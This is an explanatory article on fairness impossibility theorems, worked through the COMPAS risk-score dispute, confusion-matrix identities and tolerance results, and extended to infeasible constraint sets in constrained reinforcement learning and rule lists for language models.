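# Fairness impossibility theorems and jointly unsatisfiable constraints on learned agents

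## What does it mean for an agent's constraints to be jointly unsatisfiable?

A fairness impossibility theorem is a mathematical proof that no way of making predictions about people can meet several plausible standards of fairness at once, except in special circumstances. Statisticians and computer scientists proved the best-known ones in 2016 and 2017, during a dispute over a risk score that American courts were using. A similar problem can arise for learned agents (programs that acquire their behaviour by training, such as a robot controller or a chatbot). Designers write a specification for the agent, which includes a goal, some limits and often a list of rules. If no possible behaviour meets all the constraints in the specification, the constraints are jointly unsatisfiable.

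### The dispute over COMPAS

The score was COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now Equivant). A defendant answers a questionnaire, and the software returns a number from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to hold in jail before trial. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested there with their criminal records over the next two years. It opens with two petty thefts. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with some juvenile misdemeanours, had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and COMPAS gave her an 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted tools and got a 3. Two years later Prater was in prison for another theft, and Borden had no new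 charges.

One pair proves little, but the totals showed the same pattern. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

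Northpointe answered that this was the wrong comparison. About 60% of the people COMPAS rated as risky went on to reoffend, whether they were Black or white, so a high rating meant much the same thing for both groups. Critics outside the company agreed, including Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), whose *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* concluded that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had not shown the score to be biased.

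Yet both sides had their main numbers right. Raghavan (2024), retelling the episode in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, writes that they disagreed about how to measure bias, not about the data.

### Reading a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix makes the disagreement easier to see. It is a table that sorts people by what the tool predicted and by what then happened. Here is one for an invented group of 100 defendants:

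| | Not flagged | Flagged as risky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Reoffended | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Four rates come out of it.

- The base rate is the share of the group who reoffend: 50 of 100, or 50%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags: 10 of 50, or 20%.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it misses: 20 of 50, or 40%.
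- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who do reoffend: 30 of 40, or 75%.

The FPR and FNR run along the rows, starting from what people did. The PPV runs down a column, starting from what the tool predicted. ProPublica was reading rows and Northpointe was reading a column. The same rates for Broward County, counting medium and high scores as flags, look like this:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
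|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

A tool has predictive parity when its positive predictive value is equal across groups, and error-rate balance when its false positive rate and false negative rate are each equal across groups. COMPAS came close to predictive parity but was far from error-rate balance. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that the error rates also differed substantially at a higher cut-off than ProPublica's, which some critics had thought was too low.

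The base rates and PPVs in the table above are too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had misapplied a cut-off date, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely changes the error rates, on which ProPublica based its complaint.

According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, four groups of researchers independently concluded that no formula could satisfy both sides as long as Black and white defendants had different rearrest rates. When Chouldechova reinterpreted the scores so that the errors fell equally on both groups of defendants, the predictive figure stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, which widened the gap that Northpointe had wanted closed.

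### Scores, policies, rewards and constraints

COMPAS assigns each case a number, called a score. Flagging every case above a chosen threshold turns the score into a classifier, a yes-or-no rule. A score or classifier only produces an output for each case, whereas an agent acts, and each action leads to a new situation in which it acts again. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and may involve chance.

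Designers usually train such an agent to maximise the total of a reward, a number it receives after each action. The reward hypothesis, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues) sets out to make precise, is the view that one such total can express everything we mean by a goal. Others prefer to keep several quantities separate. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) describes the standard way to do this, which uses several reward functions, r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The agent maximises its expected total of r₀, with later steps counting for less, while its expected total of each other rᵢ must reach a threshold θᵢ. Each threshold is a constraint. A policy that meets them all is feasible, and the problem is infeasible when no policy does.

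As Szepesvári points out, feasibility is trivial when there is a reward and no constraints, because every policy is allowed, even if some are worse than others. It therefore matters a great deal whether a designer writes a norm as a constraint or as part of the reward. Suppose a designer wants the false positive rates of two groups to stay within 5 percentage points of each other. If that is a constraint, a gap of 8 points violates it, and anyone can check. If the designer instead multiplies the gap by some weight and subtracts it from the reward, the best policy at that weight may have a gap of 8 points. That policy violates nothing, because the problem no longer includes the 5-point limit.

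Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object to training on a weighted sum wherever a requirement is meant to be non-negotiable. Lowering a weight relaxes the requirement as surely as relaxing a constraint does, but it can pass for routine tuning, while relaxing a constraint visibly changes the problem. When the norms conflict, training on a weighted sum can therefore resolve the conflict without anyone having decided how. Ramirez and colleagues accept weighted terms for soft preferences, where no particular level separates acceptable from unacceptable.

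Written rules for language models contain the same two kinds of norm. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's description of how its model Claude should behave, has Claude weigh most priorities against one another. It also includes a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties, which are not weighed against other priorities but limit which actions are acceptable at all.

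### Unsatisfiable given what?

Calling a set of constraints unsatisfiable means that a search found no way to satisfy them all, and that result depends on what the searcher could change.

Some constraints contradict each other no matter what else changes, such as "flag at least 30 of every 100 defendants" and "flag at most 20 of every 100." Lists made up only of prohibitions are less prone to this problem. Anthropic argues that Claude can always comply with all its hard constraints at once, because each one restricts what Claude does and refusing is always an option. This guarantee doesn't extend to Claude's other priorities, which Anthropic says refusal may well conflict with, so a designer who made a minimum level of helpfulness a hard constraint would lose the guarantee.

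Other constraints are logically consistent but can't all be met in some populations. The invented group from before has a base rate of 50%. If a second group of 100 has only 20 people who reoffend, and the tool has the same error rates in both groups, it misses 8 of the 20 reoffenders, catches 12, and wrongly flags 16 of the 80 others. Its PPV in this group is 12 out of 28, or 43%, compared with 75% in the first. To raise the PPV to 75% while still catching 12 reoffenders, the tool could wrongly flag only 4 people, which would cut the FPR from 20% to 5%. Whenever the tool flags some people rightly and some wrongly, equal error rates and unequal base rates produce unequal PPVs. If the base rates were the same, equal error rates would produce equal PPVs.

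Missing information can also make a constraint unsatisfiable. Suppose a court requires a tool to flag everyone who will reoffend and nobody else, and two defendants have identical records, but only one will reoffend. No procedure that works from the records can tell them apart. In the model used in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016), this is true even of a procedure that knows exactly what share of people with a given record reoffend. One more relevant fact about each defendant might make the same constraint satisfiable. More computing power would not help, and neither would giving the decision to a judge who reads the same file. Raghavan stresses that the fairness theorems apply to human decision-makers as much as to algorithms.

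An agent's constraints may be jointly unsatisfiable because of how the environment responds to its actions. Szepesvári illustrates this with a world of two states, left and right. On the left, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns +1 on the main reward (the task score) and −1 on a second reward (the safety score). On the right, it can only stay, which earns +1 on both. Suppose only the first step counts, and the designer requires an average task score of at least 0.5 and an average safety score of at least 0. If the agent always starts on the left, any chance of moving right puts the average safety score below 0, while never moving leaves the average task score at 0, so no policy meets both constraints. Adding a second way to move right, without the safety penalty, would make the constraints satisfiable without changing them.

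If the agent instead starts on the left with probability 2/3 and on the right otherwise, whether a solution exists depends on the class of policies the designer considers. An agent that always stays put on the left averages 1/3 on the task, which is too low to meet the task constraint. One that always moves averages −1/3 on safety, which violates the safety constraint. But an agent that moves with probability 1/2 averages 2/3 on the task and exactly 0 on safety, so it meets both. The constraints are therefore satisfiable among randomised policies but not among deterministic ones, which always take the same action in the same state. There are still good reasons to insist on a deterministic policy. Szepesvári mentions accountability, since it is hard to justify to a customer, or to the passenger of a self-driving car, that chance decided what happened.

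### When a solution exists and the agent still falls short

A trained agent that breaks a constraint is weak evidence that the constraint was impossible to satisfy, since training may have missed a solution that exists. Ramirez and colleagues give a small example in which the task is to minimise cos x for an angle x between 0 and 90 degrees, subject to sin x being at most 0.5. The cosine falls and the sine rises as the angle grows, so the best angle within the limit is 30 degrees. Suppose the limit is replaced with a weighted term, so that the task is to minimise cos x + c·sin x. For any weight c below 1, the minimum is at 90 degrees, where the sine is twice its limit. For any c above 1, it is at 0 degrees, where the limit is met but the cosine is at its largest. At c = 1 the two ends tie. No weight gives 30 degrees, because the weighted sum is concave over this range and its minimum is always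 at one of the ends.

Ramirez and colleagues found the correct angle with an adaptive method, which raises the weight during training while the constraint is violated and lowers it when the constraint is met with room to spare. On this problem, the adjustments needed damping to settle. The researchers also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70%. None of 20 fixed weights met this target, but the adaptive method did at 15 of its 20 settings. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a fixed weight that worked, so the second experiment mostly shows how much effort that search can take.

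A policy may also meet its constraints on the training data but break them on new cases, or there may be too little data to tell whether it meets them. Suppose the limit on the FPR is 25%. In the invented group, the tool wrongly flagged 10 of 50 non-reoffenders, or 20%, which is under the limit. But with only 50 people, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 31%, so the true rate could easily be over the limit. With the same 20% among 5,000 non-reoffenders, the interval would run from about 19% to 21%, entirely below the limit.

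## What do the fairness impossibility theorems prove?

The fairness impossibility theorems concern the true rates in a whole population, so sampling error and poor training cannot explain the conflict. A larger sample would therefore not have settled the dispute over COMPAS, though it can show whether a tool stays within a limit. Kleinberg and colleagues proved one theorem for scores and Chouldechova proved another for yes-or-no decisions, both essentially by counting the same people in two ways.

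### Three conditions on a score

In the model that Kleinberg and colleagues use, a procedure sorts people into bins according to their records, possibly with the help of a lottery, and gives each bin a score between 0 and 1. The score is an estimate of the probability that someone in the bin has the outcome. Call the people who have the outcome positives and the others negatives. The theorem is about three conditions:

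- Calibration within groups: in each group, among people with score s, a fraction s are positives.
- Balance for the negative class: negatives have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: positives have the same average score in both groups.

Each condition has a plausible rationale. If calibration fails, people with the same score have different average risks depending on their group, and a judge who knows this has an incentive to treat the groups differently. If balance for the negative class fails, people who will never reoffend get higher average scores in one group than in the other, although they have done nothing to deserve them. The balance conditions generalize equal error rates to scores that can take more than two values. When the only scores are 0 and 1, the negatives' average score is the false positive rate, and the positives' average score is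 1 minus the false negative rate.

All three conditions can hold in two situations. In the first, perfect prediction is possible because the records determine who has the outcome, so the procedure can give those people a 1 and everyone else a 0. In the second, both groups have the same base rate. If that rate is 30%, for example, the procedure can give everyone a 0.3, which is calibrated and balanced but useless for telling people apart. The theorem is that the three conditions cannot all hold in any other situation.

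### The proof

An example from *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) makes the proof easier to follow. A lender scores 100 people in an orange group and 100 in a blue group on whether they would repay a loan. The numbers in brackets show how many people would repay.

| Score | Orange group | Blue group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40 (16) | 40 (16) |
| 0.5 | 20 (10) | 40 (20) |
| 0.75 | 40 (30) | 20 (15) |
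| Total | 100 (56) | 100 (51) |

The score is calibrated, since in every row the share who repay equals the score. The orange group's scores add up to 40 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.75 = 56, which is the number of people in that group who repay. The blue group's scores add up to 51, again the number who repay. These totals must match because calibration makes the total score in each bin equal the number of positives in that bin, and adding up the bins gives the same equality for the whole group.

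The next step is to split the same total by outcome instead of by bin. Suppose a group has N people, of whom μ are positives. Let x be the average score of its negatives and y the average score of its positives. The negatives contribute (N − μ)x to the total and the positives contribute μy, so

(N − μ)x + μy = μ.

Dividing by N, and writing p for the base rate μ/N, gives

(1 − p)x + py = p.

For the orange group this is 0.44x + 0.56y = 0.56, and for the blue group 0.49x + 0.51y = 0.51. In the table, x is about 0.50 and y about 0.61 for the orange group, while the blue group has 0.48 and 0.54. Each pair satisfies its own group's equation, but the balance conditions require a single pair (x, y) that satisfies both.

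Solving for y shows when such a pair exists:

y = 1 − ((1 − p)/p) · x.

On a graph this is a straight line that starts at x = 0, y = 1 and slopes downwards, more steeply the lower the base rate. If the base rates are equal, the two groups have the same line, and any point on it satisfies both equations. If the base rates differ, the lines have different slopes and meet only at their starting point, so the only shared solution is x = 0 and y = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so an average of 0 means that every negative scored 0, and an average of 1 means that every positive scored 1, which makes the score a perfect prediction.

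Equal base rates make balance possible but don't guarantee it. Suppose two groups each have a base rate of 50%, but the records are more informative about one of them. A calibrated score might average 0.4 for negatives and 0.6 for positives in one group, and 0.2 and 0.8 in the other. The two averages sum to 1 in each group, as calibration requires at this base rate, but the score is unbalanced because the averages differ between groups. To balance it, the procedure would have to ignore some of the information in the better records.

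The proof also needs less than full calibration, since it uses only each group's total score. The theorem still applies to a score that is badly wrong in individual bins if each group's average score equals its base rate. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) show in *The Pokémon Theorem* that the average score can even miss the base rate, as long as it misses by the same amount in both groups. They credit this version to Rush Stewart and colleagues. Adding 5 points to everyone's score therefore would not make balance possible.

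### What the proof assumes

The theorem holds however the procedure arrives at its scores, because Kleinberg and colleagues allow any rule for assigning records to bins. They also show that it holds whether or not the procedure has access to a person's group, since writing the group into every record turns a case without access into one with access. So neither hiding race from a tool nor revealing it removes the conflict. The theorem also doesn't depend on what process produced the data, and its definitions extend readily to more than two groups.

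The theorem depends on the outcome being yes or no. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) derive it from an equation that links the sizes of the fairness violations to the size of the prediction errors, then construct a case with a graded outcome where the conflict disappears. In a loan version of their case, the outcome is the fraction of a loan that a borrower repays, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lender can tell only whether a borrower will repay more than half. It predicts 0.75 for those who will and 0.25 for the rest, which are the correct averages. One group makes up 90% of the borrowers in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower half, and within each half, group membership is unrelated to repayment.

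Here one group repays 70% on average and the other 30%, and the predictions are far from perfect. Calibration still holds, because in both groups borrowers with a prediction of 0.75 repay 75% on average and those with a prediction of 0.25 repay 25%. Balance also holds, because any two borrowers who repay the same fraction get the same prediction.

The earlier proof fails here because it relied on having only two unknown averages, x and y, and one equation for each group. A graded outcome has a separate average prediction for every level of repayment, but there are still only two equations. Elzayn and Goldin also prove that the impossibility returns under two further conditions: a group's share of the borrowers must only rise, or only fall, as repayment increases, and the average prediction must never rise faster than repayment. The example violates the second condition, since the prediction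 jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 as repayment passes one half.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova's theorem concerns decisions based on scores, such as those courts and lenders often have to make. It follows from an equation that holds for every confusion matrix.

Take a group of N defendants with base rate p. It contains pN reoffenders, and the tool catches a fraction 1 − FNR of them, which makes pN(1 − FNR) true positives. It also contains (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend, and the tool flags a fraction FPR of them, which makes (1 − p)N · FPR false positives. Since the PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Therefore

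(1 − p)N · FPR = pN(1 − FNR) · (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

The invented group from the previous section had a base rate of 50%, a PPV of 75% and an FNR of 40%. The formula gives 1 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2, which matches the FPR of 20% in its confusion matrix.

A confusion matrix has four cells. The group's size and base rate fix the two row totals, so the tool can affect only two independent numbers. The FPR, FNR and PPV all depend on those two numbers, and in ordinary cases any two of the rates determine the third. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor in the formula differs between them, so their FPRs must also differ.

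In Chouldechova's data, the uncorrected base rates are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The factor p/(1 − p) is therefore 0.51/0.49 = 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.39/0.61 = 0.64 for white defendants. If the two groups have equal PPVs and equal FNRs, the FPR for Black defendants must be about 1.63 times the FPR for white defendants. For example, if the PPV were 60% and the FNR 38% in both groups, the FPR would be 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

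A designer could equalise the FPRs instead, but the FNRs would then be unequal. If the PPV stayed at 60% in both groups and the white defendants' rates did not change, lowering the FPR for Black defendants to 26% would mean catching only 38% of Black reoffenders, compared with 62% of white reoffenders.

The actual FPRs in COMPAS, 45% and 23%, differ by a factor of nearly 2, which is more than 1.63. The rest of the gap comes from the other terms in the formula. COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and 52% of white reoffenders, which multiplies the gap by another 1.38, and its slightly higher PPV for Black defendants multiplies it by 0.85. So the base rates made some imbalance unavoidable at that level of predictive parity, but not this particular imbalance.

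Changing the cut-off would not have helped either. Chouldechova found that COMPAS came close to predictive parity at every cut-off of 4 or higher, and wherever parity holds, the formula implies some difference in error rates. Chouldechova also considers a simple sentencing rule that gives flagged defendants the longest sentence in a range and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the two groups' average sentences then differ by the width of the range times the gap in FPRs. If the range is a year wide and the FPRs are 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, Black defendants who would not reoffend serve about two months more on average than white defendants who would not.

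### The exceptions

Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020), in *FACT*, worked out exactly when predictive parity and equal error rates can hold together, by treating the cells of the confusion matrices as unknowns in a system of equations. At least one of the following must be true:

- The tool has no true positives.
- The tool has no false positives.
- The base rates are equal.

A tool with no true positives is useless, since everyone it flags is flagged by mistake, but a tool with no false positives can be very useful even if it is imperfect. For example, a blood test might never give a false alarm but miss 40% of the people who have a disease. In every population, its FPR would be 0%, its FNR 40% and its PPV 100%, so it would satisfy predictive parity and error-rate balance whatever the base rates are.

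The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still applies to the same test, because calibration also covers people who test negative. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group have the disease and 20 of 100 in another. In the first group, the test finds 30 cases and misses 20, so 20 of the 70 people who test negative are ill, or 29%. In the second, it finds 12 and misses 8, so 8 of the 88 people who test negative are ill, or 9%. No single score for a negative result can therefore be calibrated in both groups. This difference doesn't affect predictive parity, which covers only people who test positive.

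### From scores to decisions

Chouldechova pointed out that decisions based on a calibrated score may not have predictive parity, and the loan table from Garg and colleagues shows why. Suppose the lender approves everyone whose score is above a threshold. A false positive is then someone who gets a loan and would default.

| | Orange, threshold 0.49 | Blue, threshold 0.49 | Orange, threshold 0.55 | Blue, threshold 0.55 |
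|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| PPV | 67% | 58% | 75% | 75% |
| FPR | 45% | 51% | 23% | 10% |
| FNR | 29% | 31% | 46% | 71% |

With a calibrated score, the PPV at a threshold is the average score of the people above that threshold. At a threshold of 0.49, the lender approves people with scores of 0.5 and 0.75 in both groups, but the orange group has more people at 0.75, so its PPV is higher. At 0.55, the lender approves only the people at 0.75, so the PPV is 0.75 in both groups. Whether predictive parity holds therefore depends on the threshold, even though the score and its calibration stay the same.

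Moving to 0.55 also pushes the error rates, which were fairly close at 0.49, far apart, and the blue group now gets half as many loans as the orange group. A designer who checks one criterion on the score and another on the decisions can easily misjudge which criteria the whole system satisfies.

This problem does not arise if a calibrated score takes only two values, one on each side of the threshold. Everyone above the threshold then has the same score, so calibration guarantees predictive parity.

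### Statistical parity

Another widely used criterion is statistical parity, also called demographic parity, which requires a tool to flag the same share of each group, regardless of who has the outcome. For scores, the corresponding requirement is that the groups have the same average. Chouldechova considers statistical parity well suited to hiring or admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

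Statistical parity of scores conflicts with calibration when base rates differ between groups. As the proof above showed, calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so the groups' average scores can be equal only if their base rates are. Perfect prediction is not an exception here, because perfect scores also average to the base rate.

Statistical parity of decisions is easier to satisfy. In the loan example, the lender approves 60 people from each group at a threshold of 0.49, even though the score is calibrated and the base rates are 56% and 51%. Garg and colleagues use this example to show that statistical parity can coexist with a calibrated score. This requires the right threshold and a score that takes more than two values. Kim and colleagues prove that with only two values, calibration and statistical parity again require equal base rates.

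Statistical parity and error-rate balance conflict for a different reason. The share of a group that a tool flags is p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR, where TPR, the true positive rate, is 1 − FNR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the difference between their shares is

(TPR − FPR) · (p₁ − p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the base rates. When these differ, the shares are equal only if TPR equals FPR. The tool then flags positives and negatives at the same rate, so its decisions have no connection with the outcome.

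Garg and colleagues derived this condition in 2020. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, derive it differently and conclude that only a random classifier can satisfy both criteria when base rates differ. They illustrate it with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applications for closer study. Of the 6,000 applicants with long work experience, 2,000 would repay on time, compared with 200 of the 2,000 young applicants. The table gives three ways of preselecting applicants, each with the same TPR in both groups.

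| | TPR, both groups | FPR, experienced | FPR, young | Preselected, experienced | Preselected, young |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 70% | 30% | 30% | 43% | 34% |
| C | 70% | 10% | 26% | 30% | 30% |

Under A, the bank satisfies both criteria but does no better than if it chose 30% of the applications at random. Under B, it finds far more of the reliable borrowers and has the same error rates for both groups, but it preselects a larger share of experienced applicants than of young ones. Under C, it preselects equal shares of the two groups, but young applicants who would not repay are more than twice as likely to be preselected as experienced applicants who would not repay.

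Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, recommend examining base rates before enforcing statistical parity. Statistical parity is easy to audit because it requires no knowledge of the true outcomes, and a framework from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights calls for an equivalent check when an organisation uses profiling to choose people for investigation. But an organisation that enforces such a check without looking at base rates may end up with unequal error rates that nobody has measured.

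Cleaning the data beforehand does not avoid the conflict. Several training methods re-encode people's records to remove information about group membership, in the hope that any model trained on the result will be fair. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if base rates differ and the encoded data have the same distribution for both groups, overall and among people with the same outcome, then the encoded data contain no information about the outcome either.

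A tool can satisfy both statistical parity and predictive parity, but if the groups' base rates differ, their true positive rates must differ too. If the tool flags equal shares of two groups, and the same proportion of flagged people in each are positives, it finds the same number of positives per 100 people in each group. It therefore finds a smaller fraction of the positives in the group with the higher base rate. Garg and colleagues show that the true positive rates must be inversely proportional to the base rates. With Broward County's figures, a tool that caught 80% of white reoffenders could catch only 61% of Black reoffenders. This may be acceptable when base rates are close, but the more they differ, the lower one group's true positive rate must be relative to the other's.

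### No finite checklist is enough

Researchers have long been adding to the list of fairness criteria. As Matsui Smola and Smola recount, people who studied school and hiring tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already come up with several such criteria and found that no test could meet them all. Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that even if a model did satisfy every criterion on a finite list, this would not certify that it is fair. There is always another criterion to catch, so they call this the Pokémon theorem.

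Suppose the only criterion is that two groups have the same average score. Everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0.3 and half scores 0.7. The averages are equal, but a threshold of 0.6 selects nobody from the first group and half of the second. Also requiring equal shares above 0.6 would rule out this pair of groups, but another pair could meet both criteria and still have different score distributions.

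For the general proof, Matsui Smola and Smola represent each group's data and each criterion as vectors, with different data distributions always getting different vectors. The gap a criterion measures is its dot product with the difference between the two groups' vectors, so a criterion is satisfied when it is orthogonal to that difference. If every criterion on the list is satisfied but the groups' distributions differ, the difference is a nonzero vector orthogonal to every criterion on the list. A new criterion pointing along the difference would then measure a nonzero gap that the list missed.

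Groups that meet every criterion on a given list and still differ are easy to construct. With m criteria, shifting probability between possible records without affecting any criterion requires satisfying m + 1 equations, one for each criterion and one to keep the total probability at 1. Shifting probability among m + 2 records gives more unknowns than equations, so a solution always exists.

Unlike the theorems of Kleinberg and colleagues and of Chouldechova, this result does not show that any criteria conflict, and it holds even when the base rates are equal. Matsui Smola and Smola also tested the idea on COMPAS and two income datasets. They adjusted the groups until the average of every feature matched exactly, but a statistical test still detected a difference between the groups in all three datasets.

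To certify fairness in the theorem's sense, however, one must establish that the two groups' data have exactly the same distribution, which is far more than most people would ask of a court or a lender. Matsui Smola and Smola accept that whether a remaining difference matters depends on the decision at hand. If the records can take only finitely many values, a long enough list of criteria does certify that the distributions are equal. And a designer who cares about five particular criteria can check just those.

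## Does allowing a small tolerance remove the conflict?

Designers will rarely insist that their chosen criteria hold exactly. A court that wants equal false positive rates, for example, would probably accept 30% for one group and 31% for another. The tolerance needed to remove the conflict depends mostly on how far apart the base rates are and how well the tool predicts, but it also varies a lot with the choice of criteria.

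### The approximate theorem

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a second version of their theorem for scores that meet the three conditions only approximately. Their tolerance, ε, is relative. If ε is 0.05 and the negatives in one group average 0.40, the negatives in the other group may average anything from 0.38 to 0.42. The same goes for positives, and in each bin the number of positives may differ from the total score by up to 5%. If any score meets all three conditions within ε, at least one of these must be true:

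- The base rates differ by at most f(ε).
- Positives have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups.

The function is f(ε) = √ε · max(1, 3√ε + 3/4). It falls to 0 as ε does, which gives back the exact theorem.

On the graph from the exact proof, a tolerance thickens each group's line into a band. If the slopes differ greatly, the bands still overlap only near perfect prediction, but if the slopes are close, the bands overlap along much of their length.

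In Chouldechova's data, the base rates are 51% and 39%, a gap of 12 points. For a tolerance of 1%, f(0.01) = 0.1 × 1.05 = 0.105. The gap is larger than that, so the positives in both groups must have an average score of at least 0.895, which no one expects of a tool that predicts reoffending. For a tolerance of 5%, f(0.05) is about 0.32, well above the gap, so the theorem rules out nothing. The theorem stops ruling anything out at a tolerance of about 1.2%.

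The theorem does not show that a 5% tolerance makes the three conditions compatible. It gives a necessary condition, so a gap larger than f(ε) means that only a near-perfect score could satisfy them, but a smaller gap does not guarantee that any score does.

### A sharper limit for calibrated scores

For a score that is exactly calibrated, the equation from the exact proof gives a much tighter answer. Let s be the difference between the positives' average score and the negatives' average score, so that y = x + s. Substituting this into (1 − p)x + py = p gives

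x = p(1 − s) and y = p + (1 − p)s.

If s is the same in both groups, the groups' averages for negatives differ by (p₁ − p₂)(1 − s), and so do their averages for positives. With a base-rate gap of 12 points and an s of 0.2, both differences are 9.6 points. Reducing them to 5 points would require an s of at least 0.58. In the loan example from the previous section, s was about 0.11 for one group and 0.06 for the other.

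Letting s differ between the groups does not help. Matsui Smola and Smola show that a weighted average of the two differences equals (p₁ − p₂)(1 − s), with either group's s, so at least one difference must be at least that large. Their version also allows for calibration errors. If calibration may be off by 5% and the balance conditions are relative, as in the approximate theorem, s must still exceed 0.4 in both groups. So if a court's records support an s of only 0.2, no score can meet the three conditions within 5%, even though the base-rate gap is far below f(0.05).

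### Counting the solutions

The best-known optimistic argument concerns decisions instead of scores. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) argue that practitioners seldom need exact equality, and that with a small margin of error, many models satisfy criteria that the theorems prove incompatible. Their term "fairness region" refers to the set of error rates that satisfy all the criteria within that margin.

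For predictive parity and error-rate balance, they found no simple formula for the size of this region, so they counted points with a constraint program, in which a solver finds every solution that meets a list of conditions. Each group's FPR, FNR and PPV must be a whole number of percentage points. The three rates must satisfy Chouldechova's formula in each group, and no rate may differ between the groups by more than the tolerance. With zero tolerance, the solver found 3,640 solutions, all at equal base rates. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, it found 199,314.

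These totals depend on the grid, as Bell and colleagues acknowledge, and are only useful for comparison. They also include useless tools. Suppose a tool flags 30% of people at random. In every group, its FPR is 30%, its FNR is 70%, and its PPV equals the group's base rate. If two groups have base rates of 40% and 50%, their PPVs differ by 10 points, so the tool falls inside the region at a tolerance of 10 points. But useful tools are not rare in the region. At a tolerance of 5 points, the solver found 7,554 solutions with PPVs below 25% and 10,007 with PPVs of 75% or more.

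The region is also larger when base rates are near 50%. Base rates of 40% and 50% allow more solutions than 10% and 20%, although both pairs are 10 points apart. Chouldechova's formula explains this because it depends on the odds, p/(1 − p), which increase by a factor of 1.5 from 40% to 50% but 2.25 from 10% to 20%. A gap in percentage points is therefore a poor guide to how severe the conflict is when the outcome is rare.

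### The version with accuracy

Bell and colleagues did find a formula for the region when equal accuracy replaces predictive parity. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, or (1 − FNR)p + (1 − FPR)(1 − p). If the base rates differ by d and every other rate may differ by up to γ, the region covers

4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

of all possible pairs of FPR and FNR. With a base-rate gap of 12 points, a tolerance of 1 point leaves 31% of the pairs, and a tolerance of 5 points leaves 97%.

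Equal error rates and equal accuracy can hold together with no tolerance, so the tolerance did not remove a strict impossibility. When two groups have the same error rates, their accuracies differ by (p₁ − p₂)(FPR − FNR), which is zero whenever FPR equals FNR. A tool that is wrong about 20% of positives and 20% of negatives is 80% accurate in every group, whatever the base rates are. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024) gives the same exception, written as the true positive rate and FPR summing to one. As the tolerance falls to zero, the region shrinks to the line where FPR equals FNR, which has no area but still contains imperfect tools. The 97% therefore does not show how much a tolerance would help with predictive parity, where unequal base rates leave no such line.

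### How much slack COMPAS would have needed

Chouldechova's formula shows how much a tolerance helps in a case like Broward County's. Suppose the base rates are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and a tool has a PPV of 63% and an FNR of 35% in both groups. The designer can narrow the resulting gap in FPRs by letting the PPV and FNR be somewhat higher for Black defendants and somewhat lower for white defendants. The table splits each allowed difference evenly around the starting value.

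| Slack on PPV and FNR | PPV, Black / white | FNR, Black / white | FPR, Black / white | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% / 63% | 35% / 35% | 39.7% / 24.4% | 15.3 points |
| 5 points | 65.5% / 60.5% | 37.5% / 32.5% | 34.3% / 28.2% | 6.1 points |
| 6 points | 66% / 60% | 38% / 32% | 33.2% / 29.0% | 4.3 points |

If the tolerance is 5 points on every rate, the designer narrowly fails, because the false positive rates still differ by about 6 points. With a tolerance of 6 points, all three criteria are satisfied with some room to spare. The smallest tolerance that works is about 5.4 points.

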